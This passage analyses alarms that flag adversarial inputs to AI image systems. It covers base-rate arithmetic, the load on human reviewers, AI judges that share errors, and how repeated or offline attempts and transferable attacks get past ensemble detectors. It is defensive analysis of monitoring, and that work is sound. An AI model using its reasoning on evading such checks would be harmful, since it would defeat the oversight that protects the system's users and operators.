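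Axelsson (2000) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that when computer break-ins are rare, an alarm for them needs a very low false alarm rate to be useful. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, with two break-ins that affect ten records each. Even with perfect detection, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would mean that only two thirds of the alarms were real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Research on operators of power stations and other plants suggested to him that most people would already distrust an alarm that was wrong half the time.

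When the alarm stays silent, the overseer can be fairly confident that the input is not an attack, mainly because attacks are rare. Suppose ten in a million inputs are attacks and the system misses 12% of them. About one attack then remains among the 970,000 inputs that pass. That is a real improvement, but it barely changes the share of accepted inputs that are benign, which would be 99.999% even without an alarm.

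The easiest way to improve these odds may be to check fewer inputs. Suppose only 10,000 of the million inputs can lead to a consequential action, such as a payment or an emergency stop, and all ten attacks are among them. Checking only those would cause about 300 false alarms, and one alarm in 31 would be real.

### Where the alarms go

Some systems have a safe response that they can use automatically when their programs disagree, without identifying which one is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe two from the 1980s. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and if their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected after a short delay and backup procedures let the aircraft land safely. Swedish railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed.

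When a system responds to alarms automatically, a false alarm is tolerable if it is rare and the fallback causes little disruption. A car on a motorway has no such fallback, since braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous. An automatic response also lets an attacker who only wants to cause disruption do so by forcing the system to reject inputs.

If people review the alarms, their time becomes the main limit. At one minute each, 30,000 alarms would take 500 hours, or 50 hours for every attack found. That may be justified if a missed attack could kill someone, but hardly if it would let one spam image through. A slower second check could reduce the load. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept nine of the ten attacks, reviewers would see about 309 cases, and about one in 34 would be an attack. However, every input reaching the second check has already confused at least one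 module and may be hard for that check as well.

Passing the alarms to another AI model is cheaper but brings back the problem of shared errors. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. The correlation weakened but remained after they accounted for the judged models' accuracy. A reviewing model that shares the modules' weaknesses may confirm a false description of a flagged photograph.

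### What repeated attempts do to a miss rate

A low miss rate offers limited protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each new attempt has a 4% chance of getting through, ten attempts have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once. If each has a 12% chance, that rises to 72%.

Failed attempts also create evidence, and its value depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose every attempt either gets through, with probability m, or sets off an alarm, and each alarm leads someone to block the attacker with probability c. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is

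m / (m + (1 − m)c).

| Miss rate | Every alarm leads to a block | One in ten does | One in a hundred does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 29% | 81% |
| 12% | 12% | 58% | 93% |

An attacker is less likely to succeed when the detector misses 12% of attacks and reviewers respond promptly to every alarm than when it misses 4% and reviewers ignore nine alarms in ten. False alarms make missed attacks more likely because they teach reviewers to ignore real alarms. An overseer can partly offset this effect by counting alarms per account or device, since an attacker who keeps trying should set off far more of them than an ordinary user.

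The calculation assumes that the attacker has to experiment on the live system and can't return under a new name. Someone with a copy of every module can experiment in private and submit only the image that works. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that once attackers find a hole, they may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it. A system without randomness will accept the same image every time, so after the first success the original miss rate no longer measures the danger.

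### What the alarm costs each side

Three modules of similar size need about three times as much computation as one. Each extra module also adds false alarms and maintenance, and replacing one means measuring the whole system again. If the modules' failures are correlated, each added module helps less as the ensemble grows. Kohli calculates that the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and that the first five already provided 90% of that information. Spending the same money on making one module more robust might do more good.

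An alarm that an attacker can defeat may still be worth having if it makes attacks too expensive. Suppose each attempt costs the attacker one unit, perhaps the price of a new account. A success then costs five units on average if the alarm misses 20% of attempts, about eight if it misses 12%, and 25 if it misses 4%. An attacker who gains ten units from a success would continue at 12% but give up at 4%. The miss rate depends on how correlated the two modules' errors are, so in this example that correlation determines whether the alarm deters the attacker.

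Adding modules doesn't always add to the attacker's work. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the effort of breaking into several servers grows with their number if each has its own strong password, but is little more than the effort of breaking into one if they all share a software defect. Commercial image models seem closer to the servers with a shared defect, since attacks built on three public encoders misled most of them, while a camera paired with a speed sensor is closer to the servers with separate passwords.

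Making attacks take more work helps most against people who make many attempts for small gains, such as spammers, because the overseer can tolerate an occasional success and respond to the failed attempts. It helps much less against a well-funded attacker who needs to succeed only once. It also helps less when one person can do the work and give the finished image to everyone else.
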